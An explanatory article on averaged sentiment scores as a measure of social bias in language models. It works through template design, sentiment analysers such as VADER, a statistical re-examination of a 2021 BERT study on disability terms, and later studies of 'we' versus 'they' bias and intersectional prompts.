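# Averaged sentiment scores as a measure of social bias in language models

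## How an averaged sentiment score is computed

An averaged sentiment score is a simple measure of social bias in language models. A researcher gives a model many sentence openings that differ only in the social group they name, such as "The deaf person feels" and "The hearing person feels". A second program rates each completion from negative to positive, and the researcher takes the mean for each group. The researcher treats a lower mean for one group than for another as a sign of bias. Model developers have applied versions of this test to GPT-3 and Llama 2. In 2021, Hassan, Huenerfauth and Alm used it to study how BERT completes sentences about disabled people.

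A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text which words tend to appear in which contexts. BERT, released by Google in 2018, learned by guessing hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. Given a sentence with a blank, it ranks the words in its vocabulary by how likely each is to fill it. OpenAI's GPT models work from left to right. They predict the next word from the words so far, add it, and repeat until they have a passage. The text that either kind of model produces is called a completion. A BERT completion is usually a single word, while a GPT completion is a sentence or more.

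### What counts as bias

Social bias here means a systematic and undesired difference in a model's output when only the group term changes. The difference must be systematic because a model that picks its words partly at random will produce some negative completions for every group, so one such completion proves little. In *BOLD*, a widely used set of test prompts, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) therefore define a model as biased if it generates negative text more often about one social group than about others.

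No formula can determine what is "undesired", because that is a value judgement. The BOLD prompts cover twelve political ideologies, including fascism, and Dhamala and colleagues state that they do not count negative text about fascism as bias. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's Llama 2 models, reports mean scores of −0.10 for fascism and 0.67 for conservatism in the largest base model, and few readers would want the fascism score raised to match the conservatism score. The judgement is easier for most groups, but somebody still has to make it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* that it might fall to law or regulators.

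A system causes harms of representation when it depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, and harms of allocation when it gives a group less of something, such as jobs, loans or housing. Averaged sentiment is computed only from text, so it bears directly on representation. A different test is needed to find out whether a model that writes gloomy sentences about deaf people also ranks deaf job applicants lower.

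### From template to group gap

The procedure starts with a template, a sentence frame with slots, such as "The [group term] person [connecting verb] ...". The group term names the social group, for instance "deaf" or "Muslim". The connecting verb joins the person to whatever the model will add and also influences what that is, since "feels" tends to lead to an emotion and "supervises" to an object. Filling the slots in every combination produces the prompts. Huang and colleagues wrote ten templates for each attribute they studied and used 29 occupations for the occupation attribute. With 1,000 completions per prompt, that makes 290,000 sentences to score. Given one of their templates, "My friend is a/an [occupation] and we ...", GPT-2 wrote more positive continuations for "baker" than for "accountant".

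Dhamala and colleagues took their prompts from Wikipedia instead, arguing that handpicked prompts can misrepresent how much bias a model shows in ordinary use. They cut 23,679 Wikipedia sentences down to their first six to nine words. The drawback is that the prompts no longer match across groups. The opening of a sentence about an actress differs from one about an actor in much more than gender, and those other differences may explain part of any gap in the scores.

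Next the model produces its completions. With BERT, the researcher keeps some number of the top-ranked candidate words. With a GPT model, the program draws each next word at random, favouring likely words, so the same prompt gives a different passage each time. Long passages drift off topic, so in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) kept only the first sentence of each completion when they examined the adjectives their model attached to each group. The later sentences tended to describe random events.

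A sentiment analyser, a program that scores a text from negative to positive, then rates each completion. A word like "Muslim" may itself change the score, which would add the analyser's bias to a result meant to describe the model. To guard against this, Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of religions and ideologies with "XYZ" before scoring. For a single candidate word from BERT, the researcher can put the word into a carrier sentence, a neutral sentence that does not contain the group term, and score that sentence. The Llama 2 team scored the prompt and completion together, so the tone of the Wikipedia opening also affected the score.

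The arithmetic is short. If group *g* has $N_g$ completions $y_{g,1}, \dots, y_{g,N_g}$, and $s(y)$ is the analyser's score for a completion, the averaged sentiment of the group is

$$\bar{S}_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i=1}^{N_g} s(y_{g,i})$$

and the group gap between groups *a* and *b* is

$$\Delta_{a,b} = \bar{S}_a - \bar{S}_b .$$

A negative gap means that the completions for group *a* are less positive on average than those for group *b*. Many studies also include control prompts that name no group. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model, did this with a "no attribute" template.

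Here is a small example for the template "The [group term] person feels ...". All the completions and scores in it are invented.

| Group term | Four completions with invented scores | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deaf | proud 0.5, tired −0.4, different 0.0, ignored −0.5 | −0.10 |
| hearing | happy 0.6, safe 0.5, tired −0.4, nervous −0.1 | 0.15 |
| (none) | happy 0.6, tired −0.4, different 0.0, awake 0.0 | 0.05 |

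The gap between "deaf" and "hearing" is −0.10 − 0.15 = −0.25. "Deaf" scores 0.15 lower than the control set, in which the person has no label, and "hearing" scores 0.10 higher, so part of the gap comes from the higher score for "hearing".

The choice of baseline can change the sign of the measured difference. *From Minds to Models* (2026) reports means from three GPT models for eight racial conditions and a control. The European condition averaged 0.60, the African American condition 0.45 and the control 0.35. The African American mean is therefore 0.15 below the European mean but 0.10 above the control. Some evaluators instead treat zero as the target. *MASCRDM* (2026), which scores completions of the BOLD prompts, counts a mean nearer to zero as better, so by that rule the African American mean would be better than the European one.

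Some published "sentiment gaps" are differences between shares of texts rather than between mean scores. Dhamala and colleagues sorted their texts into positive (a score of 0.5 or more), negative (−0.5 or less) and neutral, and reported the share in each class. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same cut-offs and subtracts the shares, for example the proportion of positive texts about men minus the proportion about women. Sorting discards differences within each class. In BOLD's gender prompts, 76.72% of the texts counted as neutral, a class that treats a score of 0.4 the same as a score of −0.4. The Llama 2 team used the BOLD prompts and the same analyser but averaged the raw scores. In their largest base model, American actors averaged 0.28 and American actresses 0.44, a gap of −0.16 (men minus women). That figure is on a different scale from Dhamala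 and colleagues' percentages, although both are usually called BOLD sentiment.

### Where the individual scores come from

The older of the two kinds of sentiment analyser looks words up in a list. VADER, the most common choice in the studies above, combines a list with a few rules. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built it for social media posts. They collected over 9,000 words, slang terms and emoticons, and had ten people rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They dropped the items with a mean rating of zero and those on which the raters disagreed widely, which left just over 7,500. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

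To score a text, VADER adds up the values of the listed words it finds, after rules have adjusted them for context, such as a negation or an intensifier before the word. It then squeezes the sum *x* into the range from −1 to +1. The version in NLTK, a standard Python library for language processing, uses

$$\text{compound score} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 15}} .$$

A text whose only listed word is "good" scores 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15), or about 0.44. "Great" alone scores 0.62 and "horrible" alone −0.54. In a bias test that uses the ±0.5 cut-offs, a completion that calls someone good therefore counts as neutral, while one that calls someone great counts as positive. Length also affects the score, because the word values are added up before the total is scaled to between −1 and 1. Four separate uses of "good" score 0.89, well above a single "great".

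SentiWordNet scores senses of words rather than whole texts, and algorithms assigned its values instead of human raters. Hutto and Gilbert say it covers 147,306 sets of synonyms and gives each set three numbers, for positivity, negativity and objectivity, that add up to 1. Subtracting the negative number from the positive one gives a single score between −1 and +1. They call the list very noisy and note that a large majority of its entries have no polarity. A word with several senses has several scores. "Catch" is negative in "there's a catch" and neutral when a fisherman sells his catch, so the user needs a way to choose which score to use.

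The other kind of analyser is a trained classifier. Its developers train it on many texts that people have labelled as positive or negative, and it learns which patterns go with each label. Google's Cloud Natural Language service, for example, returns a score from −1 to +1. The common sentiment version of DistilBERT, a smaller and faster relative of BERT, returns a label and a confidence between 0 and 1, which the researcher has to turn into one number before averaging. *From Minds to Models* shows the usual conversion, in which a positive label keeps its score, a negative label gets a minus sign, and a neutral label becomes 0. The result has the same range as a VADER score, but it reflects the classifier's confidence rather than the strength of the sentiment. If a classifier is 99% sure that a mildly pleasant sentence is positive, the sentence enters the mean as 0.99.

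Huang and colleagues used three sentiment analysers and compared their scores with human ratings of 100 generated sentences. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.79 for a BERT-based classifier, 0.75 for Google's service and 0.67 for a simple count of positive and negative opinion words. They kept the word count despite its lower correlation because it cannot pick up associations with particular groups from training data, as a trained classifier may have done.

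### How model developers took up the test

The measure spread largely through papers that announced new models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, included a race test. OpenAI's researchers gave the model prompts such as "The {race} man was very" and "People would describe the {race} person as", generated 800 completions for each, and looked up SentiWordNet scores, on a scale from −100 to 100, for the words that appeared disproportionately often with each race. Across seven model sizes, "Asian" ranked highest in three and "Black" ranked lowest in five, and the differences narrowed slightly in the larger models. BOLD followed in 2021 with a public set of prompts. In 2022 Smith and colleagues, at Microsoft and NVIDIA, ran a similar test to GPT-3's on the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. They combined "Asian", "Black" and "White" with "man", "woman"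 and "person" in six templates, again with 800 completions per prompt, and averaged SentiWordNet's positive and negative scores separately, each from 0 to 100. The completions for "Black" had considerably more negative and less positive wording than those for the other two, a bias the researchers called severe. Meta's Llama 2 paper used BOLD in 2023. In October 2026 Weeber, Hinz and colleagues still used the BOLD sentiment score in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, applying it to eleven models and reporting each group's difference from a reference group.

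The general formula averages over completions, but the GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing tests average over words. For GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers scored only the words that set one race apart from the others, which leaves out the shared vocabulary and tends to make the groups look further apart. For Megatron-Turing, Smith and colleagues averaged over every word in the text, and since most words are neutral, their means are closer to zero. The sizes of the scores therefore cannot be compared between the two tests, though "Black" had the lowest score in both.

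Scoring word by word also ignores context. A plain lookup counts the "lazy" in "not lazy". The GPT-3 paper gives a more serious example. Text that discusses slavery contains many negative words, so a group can get a low score because of what was done to it. The paper also notes that its prompts explicitly steered the model towards race, so the results describe a primed model and not its everyday output. *The Pile* (2021), which documents a large collection of training text, computed a similar word average for that collection, using phrases like "black man" and "white woman". Every racial group had a negative score, with "black" lowest at −0.15. The paper suggests this may be because such phrases often come from news reports describing suspects.

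## A study of disability terms in BERT

BOLD, the set of prompts behind many published sentiment scores, has no prompts about disability. In *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination*, Hassan, Huenerfauth and Alm (2021) compared the average sentiment of BERT's completions about disabled people with that of its completions about a person with no label, then examined the effect of adding race and gender terms. The added terms reflect intersectionality, the idea that someone who belongs to several disadvantaged groups may face discrimination that a study of one group at a time would miss.

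Hassan and colleagues concluded that BERT's predictions can disadvantage people with disabilities. Earlier work also suggests this. But Hassan and colleagues' averages support the conclusion less firmly than their test statistics suggest, mainly because the comparison with unlabelled people is based on 14 sentences.

### The fill-in-the-blank test

Querying BERT with templates goes back to Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. They gave BERT sentences such as "[blank] is a programmer" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she", after correcting for the probability BERT gave each pronoun when "programmer" was also blank. Their measure shows which group BERT links more strongly to a word the researcher chose in advance, and it doesn't use sentiment.

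In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google (2020) had BERT complete sentences of the form "[phrase] is ...", where the phrase named a group, such as "a deaf person" or "a person with epilepsy". They used only phrases that guidelines from US organisations recommend, so offensive wording cannot explain the results. To get more sentences, they also wrote about "my sibling", "my friend" and other relations, making seven frames in all. They kept BERT's ten top-ranked words for each sentence, put each word into "A person is [word]", and scored the new sentence with Google's Cloud Natural Language service. For each type of disability, they report the share of words with a negative score rather than a mean score.

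### Why the candidate word needs a carrier sentence

Hutchinson and colleagues put each word BERT predicted into the sentence "A person is [word]" and scored that sentence, so the disability term couldn't affect the score. Scoring "A deaf person is happy" would have mixed BERT's prediction of "happy" with the effect of "deaf" on the sentiment analyser.

The researchers separately measured how the disability phrases themselves affected the sentiment analyser's scores. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with a disability phrase, and recorded the change in score. The recommended phrases lowered the score by 0.04 on average and the non-recommended ones by 0.06. The table shows these changes for the recommended phrases alongside the results for BERT's words.

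| Phrases about | Share of BERT's words with a negative score | Analyser's own shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobility | 0.35 | −0.11 |
| Cerebral palsy | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Short stature | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Sight | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Hearing | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Physical disability | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Disability, unspecified | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Chronic illness | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| Mental health | 0.19 | −0.03 |
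| No disability ("a person without a disability") | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| Epilepsy | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Cognitive disability | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Down's syndrome | 0.09 | −0.14 |

The last row shows how the carrier sentence can distort the score. BERT produced the fewest negative words for Down's syndrome, but that phrase lowered the analyser's score more than any other. If Hutchinson and colleagues had scored whole sentences, the group with the fewest negative completions could have received one of the most negative scores.

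The size of the problem depends on the analyser. *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) compared the scores of ten template sentences with and without group terms. Google's score fell by 0.04 for clinical terms such as "hearing loss" and by 0.02 for everyday terms such as "deaf". It also fell by 0.05 for ordinary adjectives such as "good" and "new", so the drop in this test was not specific to disability terms. VADER's score fell by 0.25 for the clinical terms. A researcher who scored whole sentences with VADER could therefore report a large gap between groups even if the language model had produced identical words for every group.

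Carrier sentences have drawbacks too. They give the analyser little context, and some of the scores look odd. For example, "reported" scored −0.6, and "registered" also counted as negative. The method also suits single words better than long answers. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 newer models with 234 neutral questions and 2,106 versions that mentioned a disability, and scored the full answers with VADER. Depending on the model, between 50% and 62% of the answers to the disability versions scored at least 5% lower than the answers to the neutral questions. Some of that difference may come from how VADER scores words like "impairment", which an answer about children with vision impairments will naturally use.

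### What the earlier test found

For nine of the twelve disability categories, BERT produced negative words more often than for "a person without a disability". The share of negative words for mobility was almost double this baseline. For chronic illness and mental health, the share was only 0.01 higher. A category with a single phrase yields about 70 words (ten for each of seven frames), so a difference of 0.01 is less than one word. The other three categories scored below the baseline. The test therefore gives good evidence of a negative association for some disabilities, but not for disability in general.

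The baseline is also unusual because "a person without a disability" still mentions disability. Its share of 0.18 is close to the 0.20 for "a person with a disability". These shares may partly reflect the topic of disability rather than whether the person is disabled. An unlabelled "person" would have helped separate the two, and Hassan and colleagues later included one.

Hutchinson and colleagues also listed the negative words that BERT gave only for disability phrases. The most common was "punished", which appeared for 29.2% of the sentences, followed by "forbidden", "cursed" and "banned" at around 9% each. The list is more informative than the shares because it shows that many of the words concern rules and exclusion, not illness or sadness. But the study had 22 recommended disability phrases and only one phrase for people without a disability, so the filter was uneven and a word had far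 more chances to appear on the disability side.

### The 2021 design

Hassan and colleagues kept the fill-in-the-blank format and Google's analyser but changed three parts of the test. They replaced the single verb "is" with 14 connecting verbs, such as "has", "feels" and "supervises". They added lists of race and gender terms to a list of disability terms adapted from Hutchinson and colleagues. They also reported mean sentiment scores instead of the share of negative words.

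Combining the lists produced 21,182 sentences in five sets. Set A, the control set, names no group. Set B adds a disability term. Sets C and D each add a second label to the disability term, race in one and gender in the other. Set E includes all three labels. The counts show that one of the race and gender lists has 6 terms and the other has 17, and that each term is combined with every disability term and every verb.

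| Set | Labels in the prompt | Sentences | Mean sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | none | 14 | −0.013 |
| B | disability | 168 | −0.088 |
| C | disability and one other (list of 6) | 1,008 | −0.080 |
| D | disability and one other (list of 17) | 2,856 | −0.088 |
| E | disability, race and gender | 17,136 | −0.030 |

The pooled variance within the sets is about 0.022, a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the scores of individual sentences vary far more than the set means do.

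All five means are slightly negative, and that of the control set, set A, is closest to zero. Hassan and colleagues describe set A as having the "lower" score, but its mean in the table is the highest of the five. "Lower" is correct only if it refers to the distance from zero.

To test whether the sets differed, they ran an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between set means with the variation within the sets. It gave *F* = 116.0, whereas *F* would usually be close to 1 if all five sets had the same true mean. Follow-up tests on pairs of sets found that the control set differed from B, C and D. Set E also clearly differs from those three, by 0.050 to 0.058. B, C and D lie within 0.008 of one another, and A and E are 0.017 apart, differences too small to distinguish from noise.

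### How set E shapes the average

The calculations from here on are new: they use the paper's means and sentence counts but do not appear in it.

Set E contains 81% of the sentences, so any mean taken over all the sentences is largely a mean of set E. This affects the figure of about −0.041 for all the sentences in the disability sets:

$$\frac{168(-0.088) + 1008(-0.080) + 2856(-0.088) + 17136(-0.030)}{21168} \approx -0.041 .$$

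Weighting the four sets equally gives a mean of −0.072 instead. The gap from the control set is then −0.059, about twice the −0.028 found with the sentence-weighted mean. People with three labels count for four fifths of the sentence-weighted result because of the lengths of the word lists, not because anyone chose that weighting. With a shorter race or gender list, the same model would have received a more negative overall score. The most direct comparison for the effect of a disability term alone is between B and A, a gap of −0.075.

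Something about the longer prompts must have changed BERT's words, because neither the size of set E nor its mix of prompts explains why its mean is milder. More sentences make a mean more precise, but they do not pull it towards zero, and each pairing of a verb with a disability term has the same weight in B, C, D and E. Perhaps descriptions of a person with three labels in a row were rare in BERT's training data, so it predicted common, neutral words. Checking this guess would mean reading the completions.

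Adding a second label made almost no difference to the mean, and adding a third brought it most of the way back to the control. This does not fit a simple reading of intersectionality, in which each added label makes the completions more negative. The result does not show that BERT treats people with several marginalised identities better, because a mean closer to zero can also come from vaguer words.

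### A large *F* and a small effect

The sums of squares behind the ANOVA make the size of the effect easier to judge. The between-set sum of squares adds up, over all sentences, the squared distance from the sentence's set mean to the overall mean. It comes to 10.3. The within-set sum of squares does the same for the distance from each score to its own set mean, and comes to 467.8. With five sets and 21,182 sentences,

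$$F = \frac{10.3/4}{467.8/21177} \approx 116.6,$$

which matches the published 116.0 apart from rounding. If the sentences were independent, the chance of so large an *F* with no true difference between the sets would be below one in 10⁹⁰.

Such a small probability does not mean that the difference is large. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, compares two samples whose means are 10 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 5. With 3 observations per group the *p*-value is 0.65, and with 300 it is 0.000001, although the difference is 2 in both cases. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference, and with enough data that probability is small even for a tiny difference.

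A measure of size for this kind of test is eta squared, the proportion of the total variation that goes with membership of a set:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{10.3}{10.3 + 467.8} \approx 0.02 .$$

The set a sentence belongs to therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores. The other 98% is variation among sentences in the same set, which differ in their verbs and in the particular group terms they use. This effect is small by the usual benchmarks, which *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives as 0.01 for small, 0.06 for medium and 0.14 for large. The same article recommends comparing effects with related findings where possible and using the benchmarks only as a last resort.

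Eta squared also has a weakness here, because it depends on the sizes of the sets. The control set is so small that it contributes only about 0.01 of the 10.3, while set D contributes 6.4 and set E 1.9. Dropping the control set would raise *F* to about 155. The ANOVA therefore mostly tests whether two-label prompts differ from three-label prompts, and it gives almost no information about how disabled people compare with unlabelled people. That comparison depends on the follow-up tests.

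Google Cloud's guide to the analyser, *Natural Language API Basics*, lists 0.1 as an example of a neutral score and −0.6 as clearly negative, and suggests 0.25 as a possible threshold for "clearly positive". On that scale a single text at −0.088 would count as neutral, but a mean of −0.088 can hide a few strongly negative scores. If one completion in nine scored −0.8, as "banned" and "rejected" did in the test by Hutchinson and colleagues, and the other eight scored zero, the mean would be −0.089. A user would notice "banned" in every ninth sentence about disabled people, but the same mean could also come from nine faintly negative words that nobody would notice.

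### The control set has 14 sentences

The control set has no group term to vary, so it has one sentence per verb. If one of these sentences had scored −0.8 instead of 0, the control mean would have dropped by 0.057, enough to remove most of the gap between the control set and set B.

With the pooled standard deviation of 0.15, the control mean has a standard error of 0.040 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.07, which includes the means of all four disability sets. The gaps between the control set and B, C and D are between 1.7 and 1.9 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96 even before correcting for multiple comparisons. They are significant only in a *t*-test that allows each set its own variance. That test is reasonable when variances differ, but its result here depends on how closely the 14 control scores happened to cluster, and 14 scores are too few to estimate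 a variance well.

Standard formulas for this kind of uncertainty rely on the central limit theorem, which describes how means behave in large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on testing language models, argues against using these formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. Set B, with 168 sentences, is also too small by that standard.

The large sets have a different problem, because many of their sentences differ by one word and so are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that ordinary standard errors can be far too small when test questions are related. For one reading test with several questions per passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the ordinary one. In set E, each pairing of a verb with a disability term occurs in 102 sentences. If the scores within such a group had a correlation of 0.1,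 the 17,136 sentences would carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones, or about 330 if the correlation were 0.5. The difference between D and E is large enough to remain statistically significant even then, but the probability of one in 10⁹⁰ would no longer hold.

Miller also recommends paired comparisons when two sets of scores share the same questions. Hassan and colleagues' design suits this well. For each verb, such as "feels", a researcher could subtract the control score from each disability score, which would remove the differences between verbs from the comparison. There would still be only 14 verbs, so the control set would also need more sentence frames.

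### What the word lists leave out

The 168 sentences in set B equal 12 disability terms times 14 verbs, and a count of 12 implies that the list included "without a disability". If so, one in twelve sentences in each disability set describes someone who is not disabled. The effect on the mean is probably modest. If those sentences scored the same as the control set, the mean for the other eleven terms in set B would be −0.095 instead of −0.088. The larger problem is that the "without a disability" sentences were not treated as a separate set. Comparing them with the others could have shown whether BERT's output changes only when a sentence describes a disabled person or whenever it mentions disability, which Hutchinson and colleagues' baseline had also left open.

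The control set raises a similar question, because its prompts don't describe the person. "The deaf person" differs from "the person" both in mentioning deafness and in having an adjective. A set with neutral descriptions, such as "the tall person", would show how much of the gap comes from describing the person at all.

The gender list mixes terms for gender with terms for sexual orientation, and leaves out "woman" and "man". The study therefore cannot compare disabled women with disabled men, which is probably the first comparison many readers would look for. A mean over the list also combines gender groups with sexual orientation groups, and the two may have different scores.

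The design also limits what the study can establish about intersectionality, because every sentence with a race or gender term also has a disability term. Testing whether race and disability interact requires the score for race alone, which the five sets do not provide. Adding the missing combinations (race alone, gender alone, and the two together) would take only 1,750 sentences beyond the existing 21,182.

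### Later models and the authors' own limits

The result concerns one model from 2018, and newer models often err in the opposite direction. *Decoding Ableism in Large Language Models* (2024) reports more positive sentiment from GPT-4 than from GPT-3.5 in a test that combined disability, gender and class. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three chat models to write social media posts as disabled people. The models idealised disabled people's lives compared with posts that disabled people had written on Reddit. The group gap of −0.075 in BERT therefore doesn't predict whether the gap in a current chatbot would be negative or positive.

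Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that their word lists are limited, and call for a larger vocabulary and deeper qualitative analysis. Extra vocabulary alone would not fix the main statistical weakness, because with the present lists, one more disability term would add 1,764 sentences to the disability sets and none to the control set. More sentences would also not show whether the negative scores come from words like "punished" and "banned", or from words like "registered" that only the analyser scores as negative. Qualitative analysis could help answer that question.

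## What the average can show

Most of the weaknesses in the BERT study come from its design, and a larger, better balanced test can avoid them. The measure itself requires only a template, a list of group terms and a free sentiment analyser, and nobody has to read the completions. It works for any named group and on any model that produces text, including commercial models whose developers keep the internal probabilities private. Researchers can't run the pronoun test by Kurita and colleagues on those models. They can put the same prompts to a newer model and compare the results. They can also use the analyser to score sentences that people wrote, which gives a human baseline.

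A gap between two groups' average sentiment scores directly supports the claim that, with these prompts and this analyser, the model's completions are more negative on average for one group than for the other. The broader claim that the model is biased against the group with the more negative completions also requires that other prompts give a similar result, that the analyser treat both groups' texts alike, and that negative tone be a reasonable sign of the harm in question.

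### "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested 77 models for favouritism towards "us" over "them". Psychologists have found that people prefer their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, such as groups based on which painter people like. This preference consists of positive and negative attitudes. A sentence that begins "They are" usually describes the group, so its tone is a fairly direct sign of the attitude it expresses.

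Hu and colleagues collected 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each model, after discarding very short and repetitive sentences, which usually made up 40% to 70% of the raw output. A classifier based on RoBERTa then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Hu and colleagues report that, for the 56 models that could continue from those two words alone, "We are" sentences were 93% more likely to be positive and "They are" sentences were 115% more likely to be negative.

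These percentages are easy to misread because they describe odds. The odds of an outcome with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. The preprint of the study, by Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), includes the underlying counts, which give these shares:

| | "We are" | "They are" | Odds ratio, adjusted for sentence length and vocabulary |
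| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 48% | 32% | 1.93 |
| Negative | 12% | 22% | 2.15 |

A "We are" sentence was thus about 1.5 times as likely to be positive as a "They are" sentence, not 1.93 times. If a positive sentence counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1, the averaged sentiment is 0.36 for "We are" and 0.10 for "They are", a group gap of 0.26.

The choice between odds ratios and averages can change which model looks worse. For negative sentences, Google's Gemma-7B has an odds ratio of 8.42 and Meta's OPT-13B has an odds ratio of 2.00. But Gemma-7B rarely wrote anything negative (2% of "We are" and 15% of "They are" sentences), while OPT-13B often did (22% and 36%). On the averaged score, OPT-13B has the larger gap, 0.31 compared with 0.25 for Gemma-7B.

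Hu and colleagues found broadly the same overall result with ten other ways of scoring sentiment, including VADER, and with other pairs of openings, such as "We believe" and "They believe". Most models still showed the gap after a control for topic, which differs between the two openings and could have explained it. Of the 51 models checked, 44 still favoured "we" and 37 were still more negative about "they". The pattern also appeared in sentences that models had written in real conversations with users, with odds ratios of 1.80 for positive and 1.57 for negative sentences.

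The classifier mislabels some sentences. For example, it labelled a customer-service apology beginning "We are also sorry" as negative, although an apology shows no dislike of one's own group. With 1,000 sentences per opening, a few such errors matter little unless they are far more common for one opening than for the other.

### Comparison with human text and training data

Because the test needs only sentences, Hu and colleagues could run it on four large collections of web text that developers use to train models. In that text, "We are" sentences had 1.68 times the odds of being positive, and "They are" sentences had 1.70 times the odds of being negative. For most of the 56 models, the gap did not differ significantly from the human average. With 2,000 sentences per model, that comparison could miss moderate differences, and the pooled models show somewhat larger gaps than the human text.

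A second experiment is stronger evidence that the score measures something real, because Hu and colleagues changed the training data and the score changed with it. They gave 12 models further training on posts by US Republicans and Democrats on Twitter, where hostility between the parties is common. The odds ratio for positive "we" sentences rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the ratio for negative "they" sentences rose from 1.83 to 6.50. They then repeated the training on the smallest GPT-2 model after removing the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the posts. This time, the gaps were about their original size or smaller.

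A single number also lets researchers test changes inside a model. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) traces the same we/they gap to a small set of connections in GPT-2 and Llama models. Altering those connections shrank the gap more than altering the same number of random ones, but it substantially worsened the models' general language performance.

Comparisons between models are less reliable when their prompts differ. Chatbots often reply to a bare "We are" by asking the user to finish the sentence, so Hu and colleagues gave them a random web sentence as context and asked for a new sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". GPT-4 showed no measurable gap between "we" and "they" sentences, with odds ratios of 1.04 and 1.00, and most chatbots had smaller gaps than the base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. Part of that difference may come from the prompt.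 The chat version of Gemma-7B could answer both prompts, and its odds ratio for negative "they" sentences was 8.66 with the bare opening and 1.27 with the longer request.

The method also carries over to Chinese. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, applied it to ten Chinese models with a different classifier and found the same two tendencies in all of them. The 2026 version of the study adds that training models to follow instructions often shrank the gap in sentiment, while differences in toxicity (abusive or hateful wording) were more persistent.

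### Religion, disability and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-NEO

When prompts name groups, tone is a less direct sign of attitude, but the test can cover many groups at once. In *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues (2021) combined seven options for religion, four for gender and ten for disability into 280 prompts, such as "An autistic Muslim man". Four GPT-2 models and four GPT-NEO models (open models built on GPT-3's design) each wrote 100 sentences per prompt, 224,000 in all.

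Magee and colleagues scored the sentences with DistilBERT on a scale from 0 to 1. This classifier has no neutral class and tends to give scores close to 0 or 1, so with a mean of 0.21, roughly a fifth of the sentences counted as positive. It also rates some neutral sentences as highly negative, so the differences between groups are more informative than any one group's mean.

| Religion | Mean | Disability | Mean | Gender | Mean |
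| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buddhist | 0.37 | with Down syndrome | 0.34 | person | 0.32 |
| atheist | 0.34 | (none) | 0.31 | transgender person | 0.31 |
| Jewish | 0.28 | with OCD | 0.30 | woman | 0.26 |
| Christian | 0.27 | with quadriplegia | 0.30 | man | 0.22 |
| Hindu | 0.25 | who uses a wheelchair | 0.29 | | |
| (none) | 0.23 | autistic | 0.28 | | |
| Muslim | 0.21 | blind | 0.27 | | |
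| | | with schizophrenia | 0.26 | | |
| | | deaf | 0.25 | | |
| | | disabled | 0.22 | | |

The low score for "Muslim" is the best-known kind of result from such tests, but its strength depends on what "Muslim" is compared with. "Muslim" scored between 0.10 and 0.20 below "Buddhist" in all eight models. The gap between "Muslim" and no religious label is only 0.02 on average, and "Muslim" scored higher in two of the GPT-2 models. Only the GPT-NEO models clearly support Magee and colleagues' conclusion that "Muslim" scores worse than no religious label.

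Among the gender terms, "man" unexpectedly scored lowest or tied for lowest in every model. Magee and colleagues suggest that both "man" and "woman" are linked to the language of news reports, which often cover crime and accidents. If so, the gap accurately describes what these models write after "A man" but is weak evidence of a general prejudice against men. The gap also depends on the prompt's opening, since "man" scored highest in the smallest GPT-2 model when the prompt began with "Once upon a time".

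"Down syndrome" had the highest score among the disability terms. In the test by Hutchinson and colleagues, BERT also produced its fewest negative words for that group. Because different models and analysers agree, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one method, but it could still reflect a favourable stereotype.

### Combinations of groups

Magee and colleagues also asked whether a combination of labels can score lower than expected from the individual labels. Nineteen prompts scored significantly below each of their three single categories. Magee and colleagues report this as 8.8% of 252 prompts, but 19 is 8.8% of 216, the number of prompts that include both a religious label (counting "atheist") and a disability.

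A prompt that combines several identities can score below each of them because small disadvantages add up, so a lower score is not surprising by itself. In the published means, "disabled" is 0.06 below the overall mean of 0.28, "Muslim" is 0.07 below and "man" is 0.06 below. Subtracting all three differences from the overall mean predicts 0.09 for "A disabled Muslim man", and the actual mean was 0.10. The same calculation comes within about 0.04 of the actual score for 18 of the 19 prompts.

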